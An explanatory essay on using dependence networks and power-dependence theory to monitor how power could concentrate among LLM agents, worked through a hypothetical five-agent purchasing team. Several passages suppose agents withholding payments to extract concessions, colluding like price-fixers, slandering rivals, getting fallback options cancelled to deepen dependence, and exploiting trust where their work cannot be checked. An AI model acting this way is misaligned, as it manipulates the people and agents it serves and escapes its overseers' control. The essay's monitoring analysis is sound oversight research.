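# Measuring dependence between AI agents as a sign of emerging power

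## What does it mean for one agent to depend on another, and when is that power?

An agent is a person, an organisation or a program that has goals and can act on them. One agent depends on another for a goal if something the other does or controls is necessary or very helpful for reaching it. For example, an airline depends on an airport for landing slots, and a program that books flights depends on a payment service. Sociologists have long treated such dependence as a source of power, because an agent that can grant or withhold what others want can ask for something in return.

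The idea matters for AI because AI agents now often work in groups, with each other and with people. If we could measure who depends on whom in such a group, we might see power concentrating in a few agents, or shifting from people to AI systems, before anyone used it. Proposals to monitor markets of AI agents are based on this hope.

Most of these programs are LLM agents, in which a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) chooses actions, uses tools and exchanges messages. *Understanding Cognition-Induced Risks in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) says they can coordinate strategically and can negotiate at a human level in the game of Diplomacy, and describes them as blurring the line between tools and social actors. Developers often put several in a team and give each its own job.

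An agent has power over another to the extent that it could overcome the other's resistance, whether or not it ever tries. This differs from how busy the agent is and how much other agents need it.

### A purchasing team

Suppose a company uses five LLM agents to buy office supplies. The planner, P, decides what to order. Two search agents, S1 and S2, look for offers, and either can do the other's job. The payment agent, M, holds the only credential that can move the company's money. The logger, L, receives a copy of every message, but nobody needs anything from L.

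M also makes the recurring payments for the product catalogues that S1 and S2 search and for the storage that L fills, so all four of the other agents need M. S1 and S2 also need P, which gives them all their work. M needs none of them, because its goal is to pay valid requests correctly, and it doesn't fail at that if no requests arrive.

An order takes four messages: P asks a search agent for offers, the search agent replies, P tells M to pay, and M sends back a receipt. L gets a copy of each. After two orders, one searched by S1 and one by S2, the counts look like this:

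| Agent | Messages received | Agents that need it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | 4 | 2 |
| S1 | 1 | 1 |
| S2 | 1 | 1 |
| M | 2 | 4 |
| L | 8 | 0 |

Each column summarises a network. *A theory on power in networks* (Bozzo and Franceschet, 2018) describes a network as a set of actors and the relations between pairs of them, drawn as points and undirected lines. Dependence has a direction, since P needs M but M does not need P, so a dependence network uses arrows. Each arrow runs from the agent that needs to the agent it needs, and is labelled with the goal. (P has an arrow to S1 and another to S2, and a formal dependence network must also record that either would do.) Centrality scores measure how prominent a point is in its network, and the simplest one counts the arrows that arrive at the point.

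How far such counts fall on a few agents is their concentration, and the usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists mostly apply to incomes. For $n$ agents with totals $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and mean $\bar{x}$,

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2 n^2 \bar{x}}.$$

A Gini coefficient measures how uneven a distribution is. It is 0 when all totals are equal and approaches 1 when one agent has everything, though with only five agents it cannot exceed 0.8. In the purchasing team, it is 0.425 for messages received and 0.45 for dependence. These figures are almost the same, even though L receives the most messages and M is the agent the others depend on most. The coefficient doesn't show which agent has the most or whether the thing counted matters.

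Research on organisations has long distinguished traffic from need. Nienhüser's *Resource Dependence Theory* (2008) reviews a theory that Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in 1978. In that theory, a resource is critical if the organisation could not keep functioning without it, even if it makes up a very small part of total needs or costs. M is critical in this sense because buying stops without it, though it receives only two of the team's sixteen messages. The team could lose L, which receives half the messages, with no effect on the orders.

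We can't tell from either column whether M could get P to do something P would otherwise refuse. Answering that requires a theory that connects need to power.

### Emerson's equation

Most later work starts from the theory that the sociologist Richard Emerson set out in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). It covers relations between two "actors", each a person or a group. The dependence of A on B, written $D_{ab}$, rises with A's "motivational investment" in goals that B mediates, and falls with the availability of those goals to A outside the relation with B.

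P has a strong need to complete purchases and can pay only through M, so it depends heavily on M. Its need for offers is just as strong, but S2 can supply them when S1 does not, so it depends little on S1. The cost of the alternative also matters. If S2 charged ten times as much per search, P would depend on S1 considerably more. Emerson describes dependence as directly proportional to how strong the need is and inversely proportional to how available alternatives are, but he leaves the exact function to experiment, so it would be a mistake to calculate dependence by dividing one number by the other.

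This theory defines "goal" very broadly, to include gratifications people pursue without knowing it, and the things one actor can control for another range from oil to support for the ego. The emotional reliance on chatbots that *Understanding Cognition-Induced Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes therefore counts as dependence. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) applies Emerson's two conditions to a more practical kind of dependence, in which people let an AI system keep track of their commitments and preferences. The person gradually loses the ability to manage without the system's memory, while the system can function without theirs. If the person can't move the stored history to another provider, they lose it when they leave, which is what Emerson means by low availability.

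Power is the other half of the theory. Emerson defines the power of A over B, $P_{ab}$, as the amount of resistance in B that A could potentially overcome, and then states his central premise:

$$P_{ab} = D_{ba}.$$

The power of A over B equals, and rests on, the dependence of B on A. (The letter P in the equation stands for power and has nothing to do with the planner.)

Two features of the definition matter for measuring power: it concerns a potential, and that potential becomes visible only if A makes a demand that conflicts with what B wants. Most dealings between A and B may involve no such demand. Firms also leave power unused. Crook, Craighead and Autry (2017), in *Hold Back or Held Back?*, point out that researchers know much less about when a firm with power over a supplier or customer should not, or cannot, use it.

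Under the definition, power over B can also extend beyond what B needs. In Emerson's example, someone depends on another person for love and respect and lets that person draw him into crime. Similarly, M could use its control over payments to make P favour a particular seller. The label on an arrow records what P needs from M, but not what M might ask for.

Dependence usually runs both ways, so there are two equations for each pair. A's power advantage over B is $P_{ab} - P_{ba}$. On an invented scale from 0 to 10, S1 might depend on P at 8, because all its work comes from P, while P might depend on S1 at only 2, because it can use S2 instead. P's power advantage over S1 is then 6. If S2 broke down, P's dependence on S1 might rise to 8, which would eliminate the advantage.

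Two agents can have power over each other even when neither has an advantage. Two agents that depend on each other at 8 have the same power advantage, zero, as two that depend on each other at 1, but each agent in the first pair can make the other do a great deal. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, illustrate this with General Motors and Fisher Body. General Motors could not easily get car bodies in volume anywhere else, and Fisher had no other buyer of that size. Each had power over the other, and neither gained it at the other's expense. A monitor that recorded only differences in dependence would miss this mutual power. Emerson suggests also averaging the two dependences, which he calls the cohesion of the relation. That average is 8 for the first pair of agents and 1 for the second.

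Emerson offers two experiments on groups of people as evidence. Members conformed more when they were more invested in the group and less when other groups accepted them more, as his two conditions imply. He gives each result in a line, which is thin support for a theory meant to cover playmates, lenders and nations. The theory's later standing owes more to the research on organisations that built on it. Nienhüser judges that research empirically well confirmed, but Davis and Cobb are more reserved, for reasons of measurement.

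### How an imbalance shrinks, or fails to

Emerson thought unbalanced relations unstable. The stronger side discovers its advantage and uses it, and the weaker side then reacts.

One reaction, cost reduction, makes obedience less painful but leaves the imbalance unchanged. Suppose M starts to demand a forty-field form with every payment request. P objects at first, but then its developers write a script that fills in the form. The form is no longer a burden, but P still cannot pay without M and is just as exposed to the next demand. In people, the same process can involve a change of values, which Emerson suggests may underlie the submissiveness of members of low castes. This complicates measurement, because a record of smooth compliance can come from either a relation without power or one in which the weaker side has adapted.

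Other reactions change the dependence itself. Emerson calls these balancing operations. There are four, because each side's dependence has two conditions and either one can change.

The weaker agent can reduce its need for what the stronger one provides, which Emerson calls withdrawal. P might stop completing purchases and pass a finished basket to an employee, who pays manually. P would then no longer need M for its orders.

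P can also find another source. If the company issues a second credential to a new payment agent, M's power over P drops sharply, although M has lost nothing. Emerson calls this extending the network, and compares it to the case of home builders who all borrow from one lender and would welcome another.

Dependence can also become more equal when the stronger agent comes to want more of what the weaker one can give. People usually bring this about by conferring status. In Emerson's hypothetical group of five, the group's dependence on its most valued member is 5, but that member's dependence on the group is only 1, so the member could easily leave. Prestige and other special rewards raise the member's dependence to 5, equal to the group's. In the purchasing team, P might rate M's service after each payment, and the company might use the ratings to decide which payment program to keep. If one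 of M's goals is to stay in use, M would then depend on P for good ratings.

Finally, weaker agents can combine to deprive the stronger one of its alternatives. P has an advantage over S1 because it can turn to S2. If S1 and S2 agree to answer every request jointly or not at all, P faces a single supplier. The classic human example is the trade union, which Jaquette's university lecture *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power* illustrates with two badly paid workers who can strike together but gain little by striking alone. Among programs, the same move would look more like price-fixing. P's safety depended on S1 and S2 being independent, and a map that showed only P's two arrows would look the same before and after the agreement.

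LLM agents probably do not share the tendency towards balance. Emerson derives it from tensions in the weaker party, but an LLM agent in an unfavourable dependence looks for a way out only if its model or developers lead it to. In most of the examples above, the company or its developers changed the relation, and the agents carried on under the new conditions. An imbalance between agents could last as long as nobody in charge notices it.

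### Why a power ranking misleads

Emerson argued that power is a property of a relation between people, so calling someone powerful is empty unless we say over whom. He thought the idea of generalised power, taken literally, was "probably meaningless". The same person commonly dominates one neighbour and gives way to another, and such relations need not even form a consistent order, since X may prevail over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. He therefore objected to the way researchers of his time asked who the powerful people in a town were, ranked them, and called the list the town's power structure.

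P, for example, has an advantage over S1 and S2 and a disadvantage against M, and an average of the two would describe none of these relations. A centrality score has the same problem when it is read as an amount of power. It may correctly describe an agent's position in a network and still leave out whom that position gives the agent power over, and for which goal.

Jaquette thinks the relational view goes too far by ignoring power that people carry, or lack, from one relation to the next because of race or sex. He reports that advice he drew from the theory tended to turn out badly for people who were not white men. The criticism is fair, and Emerson partly concedes it in a footnote, allowing that power may generalise over a finite set of relations. But he wants somebody to check whether it does, or whether the supposed power is only a reputation. For a program, an obvious thing to check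 would be administrator rights on a company's systems, which matter in many relations at once.

Emerson also declined to say how researchers should measure dependence. He held that there is no one proper operational definition, meaning a rule that turns the concept into something observable in a particular study. Different definitions can serve the same concept, and their results need not correlate. But he required any measure of power to refer to changes in B's conduct that result from A's demands. A measure of need alone therefore measures dependence, the right-hand side of his equation. Calling it a measure of power assumes that the equation holds in the case at hand.

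In *International Power* (2025), the economists Ernest Liu and David Yang study the leverage that countries get from trade. They measure the asymmetry in two countries' dependence on each other's imports, giving less weight to sectors where trade elasticity is higher. Elasticity is high where trade responds strongly to price, roughly where buyers can easily go elsewhere, so the weighting accounts for Emerson's availability. Liu and Yang found that when a country's measured power over another grew, the two engaged and negotiated more, and that countries whose relations were getting worse adjusted their trade to build up power in advance. This approach comes much closer to Emerson's condition than a count of imports would, though more negotiation doesn't show that one side gave way.

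The level of measurement also matters. Government tables of who sells to whom made it easy for researchers to put numbers on Emerson's theory, but the tables describe whole industries. Davis and Cobb give an example of the problem this can cause. Pfeffer and Salancik had found that how often competitors shared directors varied with how concentrated their industry was, even though American law has forbidden competitors to share directors since 1914. The industry categories were most likely so broad that they grouped together firms that didn't compete, such as drug makers and paint makers. Similarly, someone who measured how much "search agents" depend on "payment agents" across a whole market could find a dependence that doesn't hold for any particular pair.

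In *Interdependence and power*, Baldwin describes a dispute among scholars of world politics over the concept of dependence. Some found it helpful for explaining the distribution of power, while others condemned it as "misleading". The two camps would probably disagree about one case in the purchasing team.

### Everyone needs M, and M asks for nothing

M pays what it is told to pay and has never made a demand, but every other agent in the team would be stuck without it. By Emerson's equation, M has great power over all of them. Many people's first reaction is that the power belongs instead to whoever owns M or can redirect it.

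The best argument that M has power starts from the fact that power is a potential. It depends on what would happen if M made a demand, and P would then have to give in or stop buying. The absence of demands is not evidence either way, because a powerless M and a powerful M that wanted nothing would leave the same record. Many people in organisations are in M's position. The sociologist David Mechanic traced the power of secretaries, hospital attendants and prison inmates, who rank low on paper, to their control over access to people, information and equipment, and a payment credential is equipment in this sense.

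The sociologist Max Weber offers another reason to think that owners overrate their control. In *Bureaucracy* (English translation 1968), he compares a political master dealing with trained officials to a dilettante dealing with an expert. For example, Frederick the Great of Prussia issued decrees to abolish serfdom, but his officials ignored them. If only M knows which suppliers accept which terms, the company's right to give M orders may likewise provide little control.

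Weber also gives the best argument for the other side in the same text. If being indispensable gave power, he points out, slaves would have held it in every economy that ran on their labour. He also notes that a bureaucracy everyone needs will still readily work for whoever gains control of it, so an occupying enemy need only replace the top officials. Bismarck was surprised to find that his ministers carried on undisturbed after he left office.

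The slave and the smoothly running bureau lack the ability to withhold what they provide. Pfeffer and Salancik made this ability a separate condition, which they called discretion over the resource. In Jaquette's illustration, every organisation needs electricity, but the electricity company cannot refuse to sell it. If M's software cannot decline a valid request, M cannot threaten to withhold its service, and Emerson's two conditions overstate its power. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) extends the point to AI agents in general. It argues that people in organisations tend to open a gap between formal authority and what actually gets done, and that AI agents have no analogous tendency. The paper warns against inferring that such agents are neutral or distribute power. The claim that agents lack this tendency is too strong for LLM agents, which sometimes misread their instructions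 or work around them. It may well hold for M, but that would have to be established by studying M, since the others' need for M does not show it.

Most of the disagreement goes away once one asks how long M could withhold payments. P needs payments and can get them only through M while M holds the credential. If an administrator can move the credential to another program in ten minutes, M can delay payments by only ten minutes, and P has little reason to concede anything. If the move takes three weeks, because the bank must approve it and nobody else knows the supplier accounts, M could extract considerable concessions in the meantime, provided it can refuse to make payments at all. Weber saw the same thing in royal courts, where a steady supply of candidates for promotion let the monarch replace inconvenient officials. So M's power over P depends on how much discretion M has and how hard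 it would be for the company to bypass M, neither of which appears in the table of who needs whom.

The company's power over M is harder for the theory to explain. By Emerson's equation, it should equal M's dependence on the company. But M's only goal is to pay valid requests correctly, and it has no preference against being idle or switched off, so its dependence is close to zero. The company can still make M do anything it is technically able to do by rewriting its instructions. Emerson's actors overcome resistance by controlling things the other wants, but an administrator who edits a program's goals removes the resistance altogether. Emerson believed that his notion of dependence covered most of the known forms of power, which may be true among people, but it does not cover this form of power over programs. Someone who steals the administrator's password gains all of the company's power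 over M, and through M a hold over the rest of the team, without changing any arrow in the team's dependence network.

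## How can the dependences within a group of agents be written down exactly?

Emerson left other researchers to decide how to measure dependence. In the 1990s, the cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi, Maria Miceli, Amedeo Cesta and Rosaria Conte and the computer scientist Jaime Sichman defined dependence in a way that a program can calculate. They wanted to explain why a program with its own goals would interact with another. In *Foundations for interaction*, Castelfranchi, Cesta and Miceli (1993) claimed that any account of how such agents interact presupposes a theory of how they depend on each other.

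The theory starts from what each agent is able to do. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2022), in *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks*, pair a goal with an action that achieves it and call the pair a task. An agent has the power to perform a task if its abilities and resources are enough to bring the goal about, in a given situation and at a given time. This is power to do something, and it does not yet involve power over anyone. Agent $i$ objectively depends on agent $j$ for task $\tau$ when $i$ lacks a power that $j$ has:

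$$\text{ObjDep}(i,j,\tau) = \text{LoPow}(i,\tau) \wedge \text{Pow}(j,\tau).$$

LoPow stands for "lack of power". Whether an agent has a power depends on its degree of ability, which is its probability of success. The agent has the power if this probability is above a high threshold and lacks it if the probability is below a lower threshold. The theory leaves open whether an agent between the two thresholds has the power.

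Falcone and Castelfranchi's verbal definition is looser than the formula because it also covers cases where $i$ could manage with its own means, but less conveniently. Two people could therefore draw different maps of the same team, depending on how much inconvenience they count as need.

### From four lists to a network

*On Social Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sichman and Demazeau, 2001) calculates dependences from four lists for each agent: its goals, the actions it can perform, the resources it controls and the plans it knows. A plan is a sequence of actions that achieves a goal. An agent can know a plan without being able to carry out every step, and its dependences come from the steps it can't do.

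For the purchasing team (planner P, search agents S1 and S2, payment agent M and logger L), the lists might look like this:

| Agent | Goal | Actions it can perform | Plan for the goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | complete an order | choose items, assign searches | choose items, find offers, pay |
| S1 | supply offers | find offers | assign searches, find offers, pay |
| S2 | supply offers | find offers | assign searches, find offers, pay |
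| M | pay valid requests correctly | check requests, pay | check requests, pay |
| L | keep a full log | store messages | pay, store messages |

In the plans of S1, S2 and L, "pay" means paying for the catalogues or the storage. The only relevant resource is M's payment credential.

The procedure takes one agent and one of its goals. If the agent has no plan for the goal, the procedure records that and stops. If the agent can perform every action in at least one of its plans, it is autonomous for the goal. Otherwise it is dependent, and the procedure looks through the other agents' lists for anyone who can supply a missing action. For P the result is a small tree:

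```
P
└─ complete an order
   └─ choose items, find offers, pay
      ├─ find offers: S1, S2
      └─ pay: M
```

The procedure classifies M as autonomous. For the whole team, it gives eight arrows, four of which point to M, the same as the earlier count of who needs whom.

Written as a formula, with $A_i$ for the actions that $i$ can perform, agent $i$ depends on agent $j$ for a goal $g$ if $i$ has the goal, has at least one plan for it, and

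$$\big[\forall p\ \exists a \in p:\ a \notin A_i\big] \ \wedge\ \big[\exists p\ \exists a \in p:\ a \notin A_i \text{ and } a \in A_j\big],$$

where $p$ ranges over $i$'s plans for $g$. The left bracket means that every plan contains something $i$ can't do. The right bracket means that $j$ could do one of these things in at least one plan.

The program DEPNET calculated such relations for a whole population of artificial agents in a shared world. Its builders used it to show that complex patterns of dependence arise even among very simply designed agents, and that these patterns affect how well individual agents can negotiate and which coalitions form. Sichman (1998) later built a system, described in *DEPINT*, for groups that agents can join or leave at any time. Each agent in this system works out its own dependence network. A newcomer sends its four lists to everyone and receives theirs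 in return, and when an agent leaves, the others delete its entry.

The agents in DEPINT use the network to decide what to attempt. If no agent present can perform an action that a plan requires, the plan is not feasible, and an agent will prefer a less important goal that it can reach. So when one agent leaves, this can change what others try to do, even if they never exchanged a message with it.

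Sichman and Demazeau at first treat actions and resources separately, because lending something usually takes an agent less effort than doing the work. Someone who needs to translate a word can ask a bilingual colleague to do it or borrow the colleague's dictionary. They then leave resources out of most definitions for simplicity. In the purchasing team, this would omit the credential, and the other agents can't pay because they lack it.

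### Cooperation and exchange

In the theory, two agents have a mutual dependence if they depend on each other for the same goal, and a reciprocal dependence if they do so for different goals. The theory predicts different behaviour in each case.

Sichman gives an example of reciprocal dependence in a research laboratory. A telecommunications expert has to review a paper on signal processing, and a signal-processing expert has to review one on telecommunications. Neither can analyse the other's subject, but they can swap reviews. Both also have to review a paper on software engineering, but nobody in the laboratory can analyse it, so they can't achieve that goal for now.

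A swap is risky because one side usually has to go first. Once the signal-processing expert has delivered a review, the telecommunications expert has what it wanted and may not return the favour. Mutual dependence avoids this problem. If P and M both had the goal of getting paper into the office by Friday, but P could not pay and M could not choose the items, either one would defeat its own goal by letting the other down. Sichman's agents therefore look first for partners who share a goal with them.

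Agents also prefer partners who can see the dependence for themselves, because such partners need no persuading. An agent checks this by repeating the calculation with the plans it believes the other agent has. To limit computation, it does so only if it has already found a two-way dependence using its own plans.

This shortcut can fail in the purchasing team. P needs offers from S1, and S1 needs P to assign searches, so their dependence is reciprocal. But P has no plan for supplying offers, since that isn't its job. Using only its own plans, P would conclude that S1 doesn't need it. A monitor that can read all the lists should instead calculate each agent's needs from that agent's own plans.

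### Any one of them, or all of them

An agent can need several others in two ways. In an OR-dependence, any one of a set of agents is enough. In an AND-dependence, the agent needs all of them. To complete an order, P needs

$$M \wedge (S1 \vee S2),$$

that is, M and at least one of the search agents. A map that shows only three arrows from P loses this structure, and with it the difference between M, which P can't do without, and S1, which it can.

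The formula for dependence given earlier also loses it. It puts an arrow from P to S1 because S1 could find offers, even though S2 could find them just as well. In *A Formal View of Social Dependence Networks*, d'Inverno and Luck (1996) rewrote the first version of the theory, from 1994, in a formal language used for specifying software, and raised a related complaint. In that version, an agent that could not carry out a whole plan alone counted as dependent on anyone able to perform any action in the plan, even an action the first agent could perform itself. The 2001 version fixed this, but d'Inverno and Luck's second objection still applies. If another agent can help with one plan out of several, this shows only that help is possible.

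They proposed a stricter definition, under which one agent depends on another only if every plan for the goal needs the other's assistance. Suppose P also has a plan in which an employee pays by hand. Under the 2001 definition, P depends on both M and the employee. Under the stricter definition, it depends on neither, because it can always choose the other plan. Neither definition shows that P can lose either one but not both. P still has an arrow to S1 under the stricter definition, because every plan includes finding offers, which S1 can do and P cannot.

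A more reliable approach is to delete an agent from the lists and check which of the others' goals still have a feasible plan. Without M, the goals of P, S1, S2 and L become unreachable. Without P, the two search agents can't reach theirs. Deleting S1, S2 or L alone affects no other agent, but deleting S1 and S2 together stops P from reaching its goal. This removal test on paper therefore has to cover groups as well as single agents, and the number of possible groups doubles with every agent added.

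d'Inverno and Luck also found the line between an agent and a resource unclear. An agent that always does what others ask could be listed as either. This matters for M, which pays every valid request. If we list M as an agent, four arrows point to M. If we list it as a resource that belongs to the company, the same arrows point to the company. The procedure can't decide between these maps, because somebody has to make the choice when drawing up the lists.

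### What agents believe about their needs

The dependences described so far are objective, meaning they exist whether or not anyone has noticed them. But agents act on what they believe, so Falcone and Castelfranchi add further layers to the network. One records whom each agent believes it needs, and another records what each agent believes about the others' beliefs.

An agent may overlook a real dependence because it overrates its own abilities or underrates the other agent's. It may also believe in a dependence that doesn't exist. If P wrongly thinks that S2 has broken down, it will treat S1 as its only source of offers and may accept worse terms, even though S2 is still an alternative in the objective network.

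Falcone and Castelfranchi hold that an agent doesn't really have a power it is unaware of. This is true for deliberate bargaining, since M can't threaten to withhold payments if it doesn't know that anyone needs them. But a dependence that nobody knows about can still do damage, because if M fails, orders stop regardless of what P believed. A monitor would therefore need the objective layer to predict what happens when an agent drops out, and the believed layer to predict which demands the others would accept.

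### Negotiation potential

Falcone and Castelfranchi also offer a score for how well placed an agent is to get help by offering something in return. For agent $i$ and a task $\tau_s$ that it wants done, the objective potential for negotiation is

$$\text{OPN}(i,\tau_s) = \sum_{l \in PS} \frac{\text{ObjDep}(l,i,\tau_k)\cdot \text{DoA}(l,\tau_s)\cdot \text{DoA}(i,\tau_k)}{1+p_{sl}}.$$

The sum runs over the potential solvers $PS$, which are all the agents $l$ that can perform the task. ObjDep is 1 if agent $l$ needs $i$ for some task $\tau_k$ and 0 otherwise, so a solver that needs nothing from $i$ adds nothing to the score. The two DoA (degree of ability) terms measure how well $l$ can do what $i$ needs and how well $i$ can do what $l$ needs.

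The number $p_{sl}$ is the count of competing requests, which come from other agents that want something else from $l$ at the same time and can also offer it help in return. Assuming $l$ divides its attention equally, one such competitor halves its contribution and two reduce it to a third.

Suppose P wants offers. S1 can find them with ability 0.9 and S2 with ability 0.8. Both need P to assign them work, which P does perfectly. If nobody else is asking S1 and S2 for searches, P's potential is $0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7$. If a planner from another department starts offering them both work in return for a different kind of search, each contribution halves and the total drops to 0.85.

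The division makes sense for a person with limited time but fits a program less well, because the company could run a second copy of S1 and serve both planners at full speed. P would still lose some of its hold over S1, which now has another source of work. The formula combines slower service and P's weaker hold in one number, although with programs the second can occur without the first.

P's potential for payments is zero because M is the only solver and needs nothing from P. M's potential is also zero, because its goal requires no help from anyone. So the agent that everyone needs gets the lowest possible score. This fits the formula's purpose, which is to measure how easily an agent can obtain what it wants by exchange. But it would be a serious mistake to use the score to measure how much an agent could make others do.

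Adding up the partners is another problem, because ten search agents with an ability of 0.2 each would give P a potential of 2, while a single perfect one would give it 1, even if P needs only one search. The score also ignores how much either side cares about its goal, which is half of Emerson's definition. Falcone and Castelfranchi leave such degrees of dependence to future work.

They do provide a second version of the score that takes beliefs into account. It includes a partner only if the partner and $i$ both believe that the partner can do the task and needs $i$. But it still multiplies by objective dependence. If S1 wrongly believed that it needed P, it might well make concessions, and the formula would count them as zero.

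### Making others dependent

Dependence can grow by accident, but an agent can also bring it about. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe several ways to do this, which look like this when applied to the purchasing team:

- An agent can take away an ability or a resource that the other has, or convince the other that it is gone. M might get the company to cancel the employee's payment card, so that P can no longer fall back on payment by hand.
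- It can give the other a new goal that the other can't reach alone. S1 might persuade P that every order needs a market analysis, which only S1 can write.
- It can discredit its rivals. S1 might report that S2's offers are out of date.
- It can make itself look more able or more willing than before, which has much the same effect as making its rivals look worse.
- It can advertise. An agent that others don't know about gets no requests, and certificates or a good record help to convince them. A certificate works better if it is costly to get and comes from a third party that everyone trusts.

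Some of these moves change what agents need, while others change only what they believe. If M has the employee's card cancelled, a plan disappears from the lists, and recalculating will reveal the loss. If S1 slanders S2, the lists don't change. S2 can still find offers, so the objective map still shows P as safe.

Growing dependence is weak evidence that anyone intended it, because the same moves can be innocent. A search agent that really improves also looks better, and S2's offers might be out of date. Falcone and Castelfranchi also point out that a loss of ability or a new goal may come from a third party, the dependent agent itself or a change in the surroundings.

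They also describe a temptation for an agent that notices others trust it more than its abilities justify. It can improve, or it can exploit that trust as long as the others have no good way to check its work.

### A trial in the blocks world

A 2023 simulation applied Falcone and Castelfranchi's theory in a "blocks world", a simple setting that AI researchers have long used for planning problems. It contained 32 blocks of different shapes, colours and weights, and six agents. Three agents represented humans and could move cylinders and cones, and three represented robots and could move cubes and spheres. All six had the same goal of building a stack of two blue blocks and putting two light blocks on the table. An agent got one point for each of these four blocks, one for finishing the stack and one for completing the whole goal, for a maximum of 6.

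Agents posted their requests on a shared board. When an agent found that it and another agent could each meet one of the other's requests, the two could agree to trade. Each agent had a level of competence between 0 and 1, which the others could only estimate. Each also had a trust threshold of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and refused to deal with partners whose estimated competence fell below it. The experimenters let the agents interact 30 times and averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

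In the first condition, agents could use their dependences freely and asked the most trusted partner first. The least choosy agents, with a threshold of 0.25, scored 9.3% higher than the choosiest, with a threshold of 0.75. Agents with a threshold of 0.5 scored 6.3% higher than the choosiest. The least choosy agents' partners completed 53% of the tasks handed to them, against 76% for the choosiest agents' partners. But the least choosy agents gave their partners five times as many tasks, and completed 0.67 more tasks on average.

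In the second condition, each agent could use a dependence only once, and its partner was picked at random from those above the threshold. This time the choosiest agents' average performance was 3.15% better than that of the least choosy, and they completed 0.3 more tasks. A third condition kept these limits and made three agents clearly competent (0.9) and three clearly not (0.4). The choosy agents completed 0.35 more tasks, and their partners succeeded 78% of the time instead of 63%.

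So using dependence worked better than choosing trustworthy partners when agents could try again and failing only lost them time. One would expect roughly this result without a simulation, because an agent that can always ask someone else loses little by asking a poor partner, and an agent that refuses most partners often gets no help.

The experimenters also concluded that, in a world like this one, an agent benefits more from having skills and resources that others need than from being trustworthy. They didn't really test this, because they varied how selective agents were in choosing partners and did not compare agents that many others needed with agents that few needed. The simulation also had no malicious agents and did not examine the effects of false beliefs, so it doesn't show whether an agent could use dependence to force a concession.

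### Dependence as a favour

The calculations from lists show who could help whom, but not whether helping would be worth it. *Dependence Theory via Game Theory* (Grossi and Turrini, 2010) addressed this by defining dependence in terms of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. *Dependence in games and dependence games* (Grossi and Turrini, 2011) extended the results.

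Suppose S1 and S2 can each share their search results or keep them. Sharing costs the agent that does it and helps the other. The table gives the payoff to S1 and then to S2, using the numbers of the well-known prisoner's dilemma:

| | S2 shares | S2 keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S1 shares | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| S1 keeps | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each agent gains by keeping its results, whatever the other does. If both keep their results, they get 1 each, although they would get 2 each by sharing.

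In Grossi and Turrini's definition, player $i$ depends on player $j$ for an outcome if $j$'s action in that outcome is the best that $j$ could do for $i$, given what everyone else does. If $\sigma$ lists all the players' actions and $\sigma_{-j}$ lists everyone's except $j$'s, then $i$ depends on $j$ at $\sigma$ when

$$\sigma \succeq_i (\sigma'_j, \sigma_{-j}) \quad \text{for every alternative action } \sigma'_j,$$

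where $\succeq_i$ means "at least as good for $i$ as". A stronger version requires $j$'s action to be the best for $i$ whatever the others do.

When both agents share, each depends on the other. S1 gets 2 and would get 0 if S2 stopped sharing, and the same holds in reverse. If S1 keeps its results while S2 shares, S1 depends on S2 but S2 doesn't depend on S1. If both keep their results, neither benefits from what the other is doing, so neither depends on the other.

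Earlier writers on dependence held that cooperation needs a closed loop, in which each agent gets a favour from the next and the last gets one from the first. Such a loop can join three agents even if no two of them can exchange favours. Grossi and Turrini proved a theorem that explains why loops matter, and they illustrate the idea with an old puzzle. A passer-by offers two horsemen \$100 for a race, but the money will go to the owner of the slower horse. Both hold back, and the race never ends. Then someone suggests that they swap horses, and each rides his rival's horse as fast as he can so that his own will lose.

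The theorem states that an outcome divides all the players into closed loops of dependence exactly when some swap of who controls which choice would make that outcome an equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only the choice it controls. (A player that does what is best for itself counts as a loop of one.) For example, S1 and S2 each do the other a favour by sharing, but if each controlled whether the other shares, both would choose sharing out of self-interest.

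This repairs two weaknesses of the older theory. The payoffs now include what a player gives up by helping, and the theory can predict which agreements will last, a task its founders had mostly left to computer simulation. An agreement is unstable if some group of players could make a different one among themselves that leaves every member of the group better off, whatever the other players do. In the example, the agreement to share is stable, but the status quo, in which both keep their results to themselves, is not.

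The definition requires someone to list every action available to every agent and to know how each agent ranks every outcome, which is much more information than four lists. It also assumes that agents can carry out the swap. The horsemen could do this by changing saddles. Two programs might do it by giving each other control over what they release, but only if their permissions allow it.

Another problem is that an action counts as the best for $i$ even if every alternative would be equally good. Suppose L can either store its messages or delete them, and P doesn't care which. Both actions are then the best that L could do for P, so P "depends" on L in every outcome. The same thing happens in one of Grossi and Turrini's own examples, where three jurors vote on a defendant. When all three vote to acquit, the definition makes each of them depend on both of the others, although no juror would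 be worse off if one of the others changed their vote. Requiring that at least one alternative be worse for $i$ would remove these cases.

Finally, the definition ties dependence to an outcome. When both search agents keep their results, neither depends on the other under this definition, even though each could help the other a lot. A calculation from lists of abilities would still show a need for that help if the plans included it. The lists are the better starting point for finding agents that could be exploited later, while the game is more useful for working out whether a particular exchange would hold.

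### Agents without a list of goals

All of these methods require knowing the agents' goals. In the 1990s, designers wrote lists of goals into their programs, and Sichman assumed that agents never deliberately give each other false information. An LLM agent has no such list that anyone can read. Its instructions may be vague, and it may not follow them.

d'Inverno and Luck raised this objection before LLM agents existed. They argued that a truly autonomous agent can never know another agent's goals and plans, only infer them from the other's behaviour. They called the requirement of complete and correct knowledge of others' plans "untenable".

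For LLM agents, the objection affects some of the lists more than others. Actions and resources are the easiest to establish, because developers have to give an agent its tools and passwords. For example, M holds the only payment credential regardless of what it wants. In DEPINT, agents can also correct these entries as they interact, because an agent that is asked for something it can't do refuses and explains why.

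Goals are harder to identify, but a monitor can use the jobs that people have assigned to the agents. The resulting map shows what each agent needs from the others to do its job. The company can use it to estimate how much of its purchasing would stop without M, even if nobody knows what M is really trying to do. But the map is a poor guide to how much M needs the other agents, because it doesn't show what M might want for itself, and therefore what another agent could offer or deny it.

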